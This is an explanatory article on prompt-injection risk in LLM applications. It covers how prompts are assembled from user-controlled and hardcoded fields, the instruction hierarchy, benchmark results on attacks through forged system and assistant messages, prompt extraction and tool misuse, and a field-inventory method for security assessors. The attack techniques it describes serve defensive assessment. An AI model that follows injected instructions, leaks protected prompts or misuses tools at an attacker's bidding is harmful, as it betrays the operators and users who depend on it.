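# User-controlled prompt fields and hardcoded system prompts in the security assessment of LLM applications

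## The parts of an LLM request and who writes them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Companies use LLMs to build applications such as chat assistants, document summarisers and tools that draft email. These applications usually combine what the user types with instructions the developer wrote in advance, earlier messages and documents the software has looked up. The application sends this combined text, called the prompt, along with some settings, to the company that runs the model.

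This arrangement creates a security problem because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. Someone who can add text to the prompt may get the model to follow it as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. To judge how exposed an application is, an assessor has to know what goes into each request and who can put it there. A *prompt field* is any separately supplied part of a request that ends up in, or changes, what the model reads. A field is *user-controlled* if someone using the application can set or alter it, even if the interface hides it. It is *hardcoded* if it sits in server-side code or configuration, where nothing in a user's request can change it.

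### From the browser to the model

Take a tool that drafts replies to customer tickets. An employee opens a ticket and presses Generate. The browser sends the company's own application server three values: `ticket_id`, `tone` and `language`. The employee has typed nothing. From those values the server builds a second, much larger request and sends it to the model provider. The model answers that it needs the text of the ticket, so the server fetches the ticket from its database and calls the provider again. By then the request looks roughly like this, though the details differ between providers:

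```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "temperature": 0.3,
  "messages": [
    { "role": "system",
      "content": "You draft replies to support tickets. Never promise a refund." },
    { "role": "user",
      "content": "Draft a reply to ticket 4821. Tone: friendly. Language: French." },
    { "role": "assistant",
      "tool_calls": [
        { "id": "call_1", "name": "get_ticket", "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4821" } }
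      ] },
    { "role": "tool",
      "tool_call_id": "call_1",
      "content": "My parcel was due on Monday and has still not arrived." }
  ]
}
```

Each message has a *role*, which labels its source. The system message holds the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions, which carry more authority than user messages. Providers place and name it differently. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the API reference for its Claude models, puts the system prompt in its own field, separate from the message list. OpenAI uses a "developer" role for the same purpose, and compares developer messages to a function and user messages to its arguments, because the developer's rules apply to the values the user supplies.

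Despite its label, the user message in the example comes partly from the application. The application's code supplied the sentence, and the browser supplied three values that each fill a *template slot*, a place in otherwise fixed text that the program fills when it runs.

The model wrote the assistant message during the first call. The server has to send it back because, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, so the caller supplies the full conversation every time. The earlier turns are called the *message history*. (A beta feature called message threads can store the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) Nothing in the request proves that the model wrote the assistant messages. Anthropic allows developers to insert synthetic ones, and OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role only as "presumed"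 to have come from the model. If an application accepts its history from the browser, users can write assistant messages too.

In the tool message, the server wrapped text written by a customer who does not use the drafting tool and may not know it exists. A message's role is a poor guide to who wrote its contents. Anthropic's format puts a tool result inside a user message as a specially typed block, so one role can cover both the employee's choice of tone and the customer's complaint. An early version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gave the user role two uses, carrying what end users write and serving as "a catch-all for data" that the model is meant to receive.

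A system message can also contain a user's words. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* covers the case where a user types a follow-up while the model is still using tools. For most Claude models, Anthropic suggests that the application put the follow-up in a system message after the tool result. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it recommends a user message instead, because Anthropic trained these models to resist injection through tool results, and they may mistake a system message in that position for untrusted text and ignore it. An assessor who finds a user's words in a system message may therefore be seeing a documented pattern rather than a mistake.

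A request also includes settings. The developer normally chooses `model` and `temperature`, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Some recent models no longer use temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. Anthropic's current parameter list includes an effort level but no temperature. Some settings become part of the prompt. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the reasoning effort becomes a line of text in the system message, and the descriptions of the available tools become text in the developer message. An application that builds tool descriptions from stored records therefore puts those records among the developer's instructions, perhaps without anyone realizing that they are prompt text.

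### One sequence of tokens

The JSON above keeps the messages separate, but before the model runs, the provider's software converts the whole list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols that a model processes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

In the gpt-oss format, for example, each message consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, a second marker that separates this header from the content, the content, and a closing marker. Each marker is a special token with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The next message starts immediately after the closing marker. After the last message, the software opens an assistant message and leaves it unfinished, and the model writes its reply by continuing it.

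A model learns what the markers mean only from its training data. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses user messages in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each message. Either model performs drastically worse when given the other's markers. A model also learns the authority of each role from training. OpenAI gives the order of precedence for gpt-oss as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The trained rule that instructions from higher roles override conflicting ones from lower roles is called the *instruction hierarchy*.

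When an ordinary program tries to write to memory that belongs to the operating system, the processor blocks the attempt, whatever data the program contains. An LLM request has no equivalent check between the system message and the user message. The model processes both in the same computation, and the developer's text prevails to the extent that training has made the model favour it. Researchers can only establish that extent by measurement.

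Because markers indicate roles, software must also stop users from forging them. If a user types the characters that spell a marker, the software should encode them as several ordinary tokens, which the model reads as odd punctuation. If it encodes them as the real marker instead, the user can open a message in any role. Willison (2024) reported that many implementations got this wrong. In his example, the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini encoded the text of the assistant marker as the genuine marker token by default, and as six ordinary tokens only after he switched on a protective option. Developers who call a hosted model leave this conversion to the provider, but those who run an open-weight model with their own rendering code have to test it themselves. Correct encoding prevents only forged markers, and an attacker can still write an instruction in plain language.

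### Direct and indirect injection, and CWE-1427

In *direct prompt injection*, the person using the application writes text that overrides the developer's instructions. An employee can attempt this in the drafting tool, even though it offers a menu of languages, because the menu exists only in the browser. The server receives a string, and anyone who edits the request can send a sentence where the developer expected the word "French".

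In *indirect prompt injection*, the overriding text arrives through content that the application fetches or stores. A customer can attack this way without touching the drafting tool, by writing instructions into a ticket. The employee who presses Generate then unintentionally triggers the attack. A dishonest employee might want to see the system prompt or use the model for something else at the company's expense, whereas a dishonest customer might want a draft that promises a refund, which a hurried employee then sends.

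Assessors who report such faults usually cite the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. The relevant entry is *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It applies when a product builds prompts from external data in a way that causes the model "to fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". MITRE files it as a child of CWE-77, command injection, an older fault in which a program lets outside input change a command it passes on. The definition places the fault in how the application builds its prompts. The entry also lists "prompt injection", the name of the attack, as an alternate term.

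The program in MITRE's first worked example inserts two identifiers from the user into a fixed prompt that asks the model to explain the difference between those catalogue entries. It encodes the model's answer for safe display on a web page but does not check the inputs. An attacker adds an instruction to the second identifier, and the program returns its explanation followed by some pirate verse. The fix is to check, before building the prompt, that each value consists of the letters CWE, a hyphen and digits. This kind of check works for identifiers, and would work for the drafting tool's `tone` and `language` values, because the developer can list every legitimate value in advance. It cannot work for the body of a customer's ticket, which may legitimately contain any sentence.

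According to MITRE's mapping notes for CWE-1427, a different weakness may fit when the root cause is building prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. An assessor who finds the ticket problem should therefore check its root cause before filing it under CWE-1427. The entry's claim that LLMs treat all instructions as legitimate by design is too strong for models trained on an instruction hierarchy, although that training doesn't guarantee they will follow it.

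### Three things that developers call "the system prompt"

"Users can't touch the system prompt" is a common reassurance in security reviews, and its worth depends on what the speaker means by the term. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe several parties who set such prompts: the model's developer, the organisation that deploys the model, and in some products the end users, who can write standing instructions for their own assistants. Within a single application's code, the phrase can refer to any of these:

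```python
# a constant on the server
system = open("prompt.txt").read()

# a template with slots
system = f"Draft replies to support tickets in {language}. Tone: {tone}."

# a string held in the browser
system = request.json["system_prompt"]
```

A system prompt is hardcoded only if it is a constant, so that every user gets the same text. OpenAI's prompting guide includes an example in which the code reads the instructions from a file and passes them along unchanged. Requests cannot change a hardcoded prompt, but the company can still edit it. Neumann and colleagues reproduce changes that xAI made to the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on three dates within one week of July 2025. Hardcoding also does not keep a prompt secret. In another example in MITRE's entry, a joke-telling assistant has a fixed system prompt that contains a secret token, and a user obtains the token by asking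 about it in an ordinary message. MITRE first proposes adding an instruction to refuse such requests, then the stronger remedy of leaving the secret out, since anything the model receives may come back to the user.

The template is harder to judge because most of it looks constant and the file that holds it may never change, yet whoever controls the value in a slot writes part of the system prompt. If the drafting tool filled `tone` straight from the browser's request, as in the code above, an edited value would reach the model as the developer's own instruction. The same value would have less authority in the user message. Such templates are common. OpenAI's guide says that a developer message generally ends with context that may differ between requests. Anthropic warns against placing context from outside the conversation, such as web pages and retrieved documents, directly in a system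 message, because that gives it the authority of the operator, the company that runs the application. A slot can be harmless, for example when the server keeps a list of six tones and uses the request only to choose among them, so the user cannot write any of the text.

When the system prompt is hardcoded in the page's script, the browser sends it to the server as a field in the request, and the server forwards it to the provider. Anyone can replace it using the browser's developer tools. The fault is less obvious when the server accepts a whole list of messages from the browser and forwards it without checking the role labels, which lets users add system messages of their own. AI SDK's *Prompts*, a documentation page for a widely used TypeScript toolkit, describes a default that guards against this. The toolkit rejects system messages inside the message list unless the developer sets `allowSystemInMessages`,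 and the page warns that users may override the system prompt if that option is set. Searching the code for the option is a quick way to find applications that have turned off the protection.

The `tone` value has the same author in every version of the drafting tool, but its authority depends on which message contains it. The customer writes the complaint, which reaches the model as a tool result. For every field, an assessor therefore has to ask both who can write it and in which role the model reads it.

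## What separating system and user text does to injection risk

Moving the drafting tool's `tone` value from the system message to the user message changes only the label on the text, but this can affect whether an attack succeeds. How often it does depends on the model's training, the attacker's goal and the wording of the system prompt.

### How models learn to rank roles

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They fine-tuned language models on a synthetic dataset of conflicting instructions, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of training example, in which a user tries to override the system message and the model declines. Commercial providers have since adopted the method. Other researchers have added a learned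 signal to each token that marks it as system, user or data text, or have used reinforcement learning to reward models for resolving conflicts correctly.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, put the rule in a precise form. They rank system messages above user messages, user messages above earlier conversation, and earlier conversation above tool results. If *I* is the set of all instructions in a request, the model should follow the set

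*A* = { *i* in *I* : no *j* in *I* both outranks *i* and conflicts with *i* }

A higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower-ranked one only when the two conflict. Kariyappa and Suh also count implicit conflicts, where a request goes beyond what the higher-ranked party authorised and the model has to infer the limits.

The rule also requires the model to decide what counts as an instruction, which can change with the task. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, an email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is information to report. If the user wants the model to answer them, the question is a request to act on, and it may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details. The drafting tool regularly faces this harder case because it has to respond to customers' requests, so it cannot treat everything in a ticket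 as inert data.

OpenAI publishes its own version of the ranking, called the chain of command, in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need to go beyond their specific instructions and use judgment in situations those instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One difference he noted that is relevant to injection is that the new list of risks names manipulation by third parties separately, while the old one had a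 general entry for harmful instructions.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also has a rule that later instructions replace earlier ones of equal rank. This rule makes template slots in a system prompt riskier. Suppose the drafting tool inserts `tone` after the sentence that forbids promising refunds, and an attacker edits the value to contradict that sentence. Both instructions now carry the developer's authority, so under this rule the attacker's would replace the prohibition because it comes later.

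The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect it, so an assessor still needs measurements of how they behave.

### The same attack in three roles

Kaya and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much an attacker gains by forging messages in privileged roles. They had surveyed chatbot plugins for websites and found several that let visitors do this, so they simulated a sales chatbot for a brand of water bottles. They tested 11 commercial models, five from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google, with three system prompts. The basic prompt told the model to act as a sales agent and respond positively. The strict prompt also banned tasks unrelated to that role, and a third version added an explicit ban on coding. The researchers based the basic and strict prompts on ones they had extracted from live websites.

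Each attack had one of three goals. The off-task attack tried to make the model write a short Python program, which stood for any use of the company's paid model for someone else's purposes. The extraction attack tried to make it reveal its system prompt. The tool attack targeted a feature that posts a notice to a fixed staff channel when a customer mentions certain topics, and tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link to a channel that the whole organisation reads.

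For the system and assistant roles, the researchers inserted the attack instructions as a separate message and then sent a short user message to trigger the behaviour. For the user role, they combined both in a single user message, which is all an ordinary visitor can send. They ran every combination ten times. Only the OpenAI models accepted additional system messages, so the other two providers have no results for that role. (Anthropic's documentation now covers system messages in the middle of a conversation, so the gap in the data should not be taken for a permanent protection.)

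The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs. Each cell lists the user, assistant and system roles in that order.

| Goal | Models | Basic prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt that bans coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task request | OpenAI | 0 / 5.2 / 9.8 | 0 / 2.2 / 6.2 | 0 / 0 / 2.4 |
| | Anthropic | 0 / 3.3 / – | 0 / 3.3 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
| | Gemini | 3.7 / 9.7 / – | 0 / 7.0 / – | 0 / 5.7 / – |
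| Prompt extraction | OpenAI | 1.2 / 3.4 / 5.4 | 0 / 2.6 / 6.0 | 0 / 3.2 / 6.0 |
| | Anthropic | 0 / 3.3 / – | 0 / 0 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
| | Gemini | 8.3 / 6.0 / – | 0 / 9.7 / – | 0.3 / 10.0 / – |
| Tool misuse | OpenAI | 0.2 / 0.4 / 3.0 | 0 / 3.4 / 4.0 | 0.2 / 3.6 / 6.0 |
| | Anthropic | 3.3 / 7.3 / – | 4.0 / 9.0 / – | 3.3 / 10.0 / – |
| | Gemini | 10.0 / 9.7 / – | 10.0 / 10.0 / – | 10.0 / 10.0 / – |

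With the basic prompt, off-task requests to the OpenAI models succeeded almost every time when placed in the system role, about half the time in the assistant role, and never in the user role. Claude Sonnet 4 misused the tool in all 30 runs when the attack came from the assistant role and in none of 30 when it came from the user role.

OpenAI's published ranking for its gpt-oss models puts assistant messages below user messages, as does the ranking that Kariyappa and Suh use. But in the experiment, forged assistant messages usually worked better than user messages. On average, they did worse in only two cases, both involving Gemini models under the basic prompt: prompt extraction and, by a small margin, tool misuse. A plausible reason for their general advantage is that a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. The test was also slightly uneven, since an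 attacker in the assistant role got two messages and an attacker in the user role got one.

Kaya and colleagues attribute the gap to what the training covered. Hierarchy training teaches a model to resist users who try to override the system message. An attacker who can change the role label, which can take as little as one token, makes a request that the training did not prepare the model for. A developer who pastes user text into the system prompt gives attackers much the same advantage.

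These figures will become outdated, since all 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. The attacks were also simple. For each goal, the researchers wrote five versions and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models, without trying advanced methods. A zero in the table therefore means that one fairly ordinary attack failed every time.

### Why stricter prompts did not protect the tool

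Stricter system prompts worked well against off-task requests. When OpenAI models were attacked from the system role, the success rate fell from 98% to 62% under the strict prompt and to 24% under the prompt that also banned coding. From the user role, no off-task request succeeded on any of the 11 models under either strict prompt.

The rule for conflicting instructions helps explain this. The basic prompt had no sentence about programming, so the model had to infer that a water-bottle salesman should not write Python. The strict prompt made the conflict explicit, and the third prompt named the exact activity.

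The same additions did not help against tool misuse. From the user role, Gemini models misused the tool in all 90 runs across the three prompts. Anthropic's average stayed between 3.3 and 4.0, almost all of it from its smallest model, Claude Haiku 3.5. From the system role, OpenAI models did worse under the stricter prompts.

The chatbot's job included sending notices, so a ban on unrelated tasks did not cover it. The attack changed two details of this permitted action, the channel and the topic. A separate block of tool instructions governed those details, and none of the three prompts strengthened that block. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the robustness of a system prompt is largely independent of that of tool instructions. When they had a language model rewrite the tool instructions with explicit rules, such as using only the preconfigured channel and topics, attack success fell by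 40 to 75 percent.

In the drafting tool, a line such as "only help with customer support" should therefore discourage an employee from using the tool for homework, but it offers little protection for `get_ticket`, because fetching tickets is part of customer support.

### What newer models do

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides a broader and more recent measurement. The researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, with five runs of each. In 499 scenarios, a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In 1,824, text returned by a tool conflicts with the user's request. The remaining 365 contain no conflict and check that the models can still do ordinary work.

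A program checks each scenario's pass condition, sometimes with help from a language model acting as judge. In a simple case, the system prompt forbids a certain word, and the model passes if it avoids that word. The user either asks for the word outright or makes an innocent-looking request that would naturally produce it, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the forbidden word is "example". The judge's verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses that people had also labelled.

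On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's task against tool text in 69.6%. (The averages give equal weight to each type of rule.) In scenarios without a conflict they scored 96.6% and 98.3%, so the failures come mostly from the conflicts. The spread between models was very wide:

| Model | System prompt upheld against user | User's task upheld against tool text |
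|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

An assessor cannot infer how well a model resists injected tool text from how well it holds its system prompt against users. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at holding a system prompt against users, yet Grok followed injected tool text in more than a third of cases and Opus in none. The researchers accessed models through OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, and ran some on their own servers. They did not test Google's hosted Gemini models, so the benchmark does not show whether those models have improved since Kaya and colleagues tested them.

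Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models complied 53.2% of the time when the system prompt prohibited every tool call, 89.5% when it banned one named tool, and 91.5% when it restricted a tool's arguments and targets. This fits the explanation for the failed prompts in the water-bottle experiment, since here the system prompts spelled out which arguments were allowed.

When conflicting instructions arrived through a tool, models were better at refusing dangerous actions than at preventing changes to their answers. They resisted 94.0% of attempts to make them close other customers' tickets, but only 46.2% of attempts to make them append a passage to the answer and 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what the tool had returned. The drafting tool writes replies to customers, so a customer who tries to get an unauthorised promise into a reply is using the kind of attack that models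 resist least often.

Firmer wording also helped. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain rule with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, and average compliance with the system prompt rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A third version, which also dictated the exact refusal, scored 85.0%, but models had to produce the scripted refusal to pass, so the drop does not show that they broke the original rule more often. Warnings about untrusted tool text raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite went from 31.6% to only 35.2%, so a team that copies a warning from another product has to test it on its own model.

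The scenarios come from templates, and each gives the attacker one user message or one piece of tool text. Nobody revised an attack after it failed. High scores therefore show resistance to a fixed set of attacks, and are weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who keeps revising.

### Where reasoning models lose the rule

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes it possible to see where a failure occurs. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, used this to sort failures by the first step that went wrong:

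- The model misses or misstates a relevant instruction.
- It finds the relevant instructions but ranks them wrongly or overlooks the conflict.
- It reasons its way to the right decision and then gives an answer that breaks the rule anyway.

One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an existing set of conflicts between system and user messages. The set had 541 examples with rules about form, such as the number of bullet points, and 1,860 with attempts to extract protected text or gain access. To imitate a longer conversation, the study placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request. A program checked the final answers, and a language model then read the reasoning behind each failure and classified it.

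Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew, especially with rules about form. When no exchanges separated the two instructions, Qwen mostly identified both but ranked them wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly missed the system instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to protect text from extraction, the failure was mostly in the final answer. In one example, the system message contains an access code and forbids revealing it, and the user asks for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model's reasoning includes the rule that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode in its answer contains the code.

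A smaller experiment isolated the effect of conversation length. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the last message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, so it could recognise the conflict and still fail to act on it.

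Kariyappa and Suh used that ability as a defence. In one version, the model checks the input for conflicts while it prepares its answer, and starts again with a warning if it finds one. This added 17% to the median response time for harmless requests. In the other, it reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary, which added 48%. Reviewing the draft reduced failures on rules about form by 81 to 99% across the three models in this test.

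The gains were smaller against stronger attacks. The researchers had another model rewrite each attack up to eight times, using feedback on what had failed. Against these attacks, the better of the two checks cut successes on GPT-5.3 by 45%. The input check had flagged nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model complied despite the warning.

### Why separation is not access control

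An access control is a check whose result does not depend on how persuasively someone asks. If an employee isn't allowed to open a colleague's tickets, the ticket database blocks every attempt. A role label, unlike the processor's memory check described earlier, does not enforce anything.

The arithmetic inside the model makes this concrete. LLMs process text in layers, and each layer contains many components called attention heads. To work out the next word, a head computes a weighted sum over the whole request:

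*output* = Σ *α*ₜ *v*ₜ

Here *v*ₜ is the information the head takes from token *t*, and *α*ₜ is the weight it gives that token. The weights are positive and add up to one. System text and user text both enter the sum, and training can only influence how much each contributes.

Zeng and colleagues examined these contributions in three open-weight models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and one from Qwen 2.5. When system and user messages conflicted, the models followed the system message less than 18% of the time. In a typical failure, attention concentrated on the user's instruction, particularly in the later layers. The researchers then found the heads where the user's instruction contributed more to the first word of the answer, and in those heads they scaled the system text's values up and the user text's values down. Compliance with the system message rose to as much as 92%. When they instead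 added a sentence telling the model it must always follow the system's constraint, compliance reached 31.7% at best.

Even after the successful repair, the model follows the user in 8% of conflicts. The repair also requires access to the model's internal values, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

### Whether to rely on it

There is a good case for relying on separation. It takes almost no work, since a developer only has to put a value in a different message. It works for free text, such as the body of a ticket, where no list of permitted values is possible. The measured benefit is large, and the best models of 2026 uphold their system prompts in well over 90% of benchmark conflicts while handling ordinary requests normally. In many applications the remaining failures do little harm. If an employee occasionally gets the drafting tool to write a birthday poem, the company loses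 a little money. Providers also design their training for separated prompts, so the application benefits when the provider improves its models.

The case against relying on this separation is that each of these figures holds only for a particular combination of model, system prompt, conversation length and attack. A company that switches to a cheaper model may go from 98% to 60% without changing its prompt. A long conversation can have a similar effect. Some models also respond more to claims of authority in the text than to the role of the message. Zeng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the same user message and attributed one to a more authoritative source, such as a chief executive rather than an intern. The three models followed the instruction from the more authoritative source 31 to 61% of the time, far more often than they had followed real system messages. Attackers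 can choose their words freely and try again after a refusal.

Both arguments are sound because they apply to different decisions. The evidence supports keeping user text out of the system prompt wherever possible, since moving it there can turn an attack that always fails into one that nearly always works. It does not support letting the model decide what someone is entitled to. In the drafting tool, "Never promise a refund" governs wording, so it has to go in the prompt, and the company should expect it to fail sometimes and have an employee read each draft. "Only fetch tickets this employee may see" governs access, so it belongs in the server code behind `get_ticket`, which can check the employee's permissions before returning anything. Server code can also stop the notification attack. If the server sets the channel and the model cannot supply one, an instruction to post elsewhere has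 no effect, whichever role it arrives in.

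## Making an inventory of the fields a user can influence

A developer can keep a value out of the system prompt, or check it in server code, only after noticing that the value exists. Memory is a poor guide here, because people remember the form they designed better than the request it produces. An inventory puts every field of every request into a table, with its author and its role. The work goes in this order:

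1. List every feature that calls a model.
2. Record the request that the browser sends for each feature, and the response.
3. Change one value at a time and watch for an effect.
4. Read the server code that assembles the prompt.
5. Note where the content of each slot comes from and in which role the model reads it.
6. Look for values that the server accepts although the interface never sends them.

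The assessor needs the owner's permission and preferably a test copy of the application filled with invented tickets, because a changed request can trigger any tool the model has. For this reason, Kaya and colleagues decided against questioning live chatbots about their tools.

### Finding the features and recording their traffic

Many features that call a model have no text box, which makes them easier to overlook than a chat window. Thacker, a security researcher who wrote a guide to testing AI applications, describes a system that reads server logs for errors and opens a ticket for each one. Anyone who can cause an error containing their own words can get those words to the model. At the support company, the list might include the Generate and Regenerate buttons, a summary that appears when an employee opens a ticket, and a nightly job that sorts new tickets by topic.

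Users can also reach one feature through two addresses. In Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat platform, the main chat address checked whether the user was entitled to the requested model. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44556*, a second address checked only that the user had logged in, then forwarded the request with whatever model ID it contained. An assessor who tested only the main chat address would have wrongly recorded the model setting as protected.

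For each feature, the assessor opens the browser's developer tools, uses the feature once normally and saves the request. Kaya and colleagues began the same way in their survey of 17 chatbot plugins. Fourteen plugins sent each message as an ordinary web request. The other three used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open, so an assessor has to look for the messages inside it. Saving the second request of a conversation also helps, because comparing it with the first shows whether the browser resends earlier messages, as it did in eight of the plugins.

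The responses need the same attention. The most widely used plugin sent the browser details of every tool call, including the arguments and the result before the model had processed it. The researchers could therefore see from the traffic which tools websites had switched on.

Sometimes the recording shows that requests go directly from the user's device to the provider, with no application server in between. One plugin, active on more than 130 websites in August 2024, contacted OpenAI from the visitor's browser, where the website owner's access key was readable. Every field is user-controlled in this design because the visitor can rewrite the whole request. Anyone who copies the key can also spend the owner's credit.

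### Changing one value at a time

Before changing anything, the assessor resends the recorded request unchanged several times to confirm that the feature works. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked websites, 37 of the 162 chatbots they could see did not answer, 13 of them because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. An assessor who alters a value first may blame the alteration for a failure like that. The repeats also show how much the drafts vary when the request stays the same.

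Next, the assessor changes a single value, first to another option on the menu and then to a harmless value that is not on it. Suppose the drafting tool's menu has six tones, and the assessor sends "telegraphic", which is not one of them. If the draft comes back in clipped half-sentences, the server has passed the word on and `tone` is a free-text field. If the server rejects the request, it checks the value. An ordinary-looking draft is inconclusive, because the server may have replaced the unknown word with a default, or the model may have received the word and ignored it.

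Input token counts can resolve some of these cases. Providers record them for billing, so if a long but harmless value raises the count, the text went into the prompt, even if the draft shows no sign of it. Repeating the test also helps. If a changed value affects one draft in five on average, five attempts will miss the effect about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and ten attempts about a tenth of the time.

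An error message may show how far a value got. When a forged system message was sent to an Anthropic or Google model, which rejected extra system messages at the time, the plugins usually returned the provider's own error. In those cases, the plugin had forwarded the forged message to the provider without blocking it.

The role in which a value reaches the model is harder to establish from outside. For the plugins on their own test website, Kaya and colleagues read it from OpenAI's request logs, which they could open because they had supplied the access key. They had no such logs for most of the commercial plugins, so they used the plugin's settings page to write a system prompt that told the model to disclose its messages on request. Then they asked the chatbot about a product, which made the plugin look up a product page, and asked which role had sent the page's text. They repeated this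 for five products and took the majority answer. The method gave the right role in their tests whenever the model complied, but it requires control of the system prompt, which someone testing another company's application does not have.

### From the server code to the table

A reviewer with access to the code can read the roles directly. In the drafting tool, the code that builds the user message might look like this:

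```python
r = request.json

user_message = (
    f"Draft a reply to ticket {r['ticket_id']}. "
    f"Tone: {r['tone']}. Language: {r['language']}."
)
```

Nothing between the first statement and the second compares a value with a list, so all three slots accept any text, whatever the menus offer. Before recording this, the reviewer should look for a check elsewhere, since many web frameworks validate requests before this code runs. If there is none, the inventory for the Generate button looks like this:

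| Field | Who writes it | Allowed values | Role it reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket_id` | Employee, by opening a ticket | Interface: the open ticket. Server: any string | User message, then the model's call to `get_ticket` | Decides whose complaint the model reads |
| `tone` | Employee, through a menu | Interface: six tones. Server: any string | User | Sets the style, or adds any other request |
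| `language` | Employee, through a menu | Interface: listed languages. Server: any string | User | Sets the language, or adds any other request |
| Ticket text | Customer | Whatever the support form accepts | Tool | Supplies the facts, and possibly instructions |
| Fixed instructions | Developer | One constant text | System | Set the rules, such as the ban on promising refunds |
| `model` | Developer, in server configuration | One value, absent from the Generate request | None, since it is a setting | Decides which model answers, and so how well it resists injection |

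Developers can most easily leave out the row for the ticket text, because when they ask "what can our users type?" they think of the employees and forget the customers who write the tickets. The second column should therefore name a person or group instead of answering yes or no. One tool result can also need several rows. If `get_ticket` returns the customer's display name and the subject line along with the complaint, the customer may have written all three.

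An edited `ticket_id` can contain a sentence, as an edited `tone` can, or it can be the valid number of a ticket that the employee should not see. Checking that the value consists of digits removes only the first risk. The permission check behind `get_ticket` prevents access to unauthorized tickets, and it also applies when text in a ticket causes the model to request another ticket number.

The `model` entry needs a test even though the browser never sends that field with Generate. The Regenerate button does send it, and if both buttons share server code, the server may use a `model` value added to a Generate request. The entry for the fixed instructions is correct only if their text is a constant. Some applications that seemed to have fixed prompts turned out to let users read or alter them.

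### Values that the interface never sends

LibreChat is an open-source chat application in which users can save prompts in groups and share them. A shared prompt is a database record that the application can edit, although it looks fixed to colleagues who only pick it from a list. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66451 Detail* (2025), in versions up to 0.8.0 the server function that handled edits to a prompt group passed the whole body of the browser's request to the function that updates the record. The server did not restrict the request to the fields a user was supposed to change, so a user could add other fields to it.

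Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in LibreChat* lists the extra fields as `author` and `authorName`, which record who owns a prompt, and gives unauthorised access to prompts as the result. The project's title for the flaw, in MITRE's *LibreChat's Improper Input Validation in Prompt Creation API Enables Unauthorized Permission Changes* (2025), also refers to permissions. The flaw could undermine the rule about who may rewrite a prompt's text, though these descriptions do not show that it let an outsider rewrite the text in one step. An inventory limited to the text would not record that rule.

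A tester without access to the code can look for this kind of fault by comparing the fields the server returns with those the browser sends. A documentation page for LibreChat's API, hosted by Mintlify, lists four fields for an edit request: the name, description, category and a one-line summary. The returned record also contains the author's ID and name, a flag that makes the group public, and the ID of the prompt currently in use. On a test copy, the tester can add each field that appears only in the response to a request, then fetch the record again. If the field's value has changed, the server accepted it.

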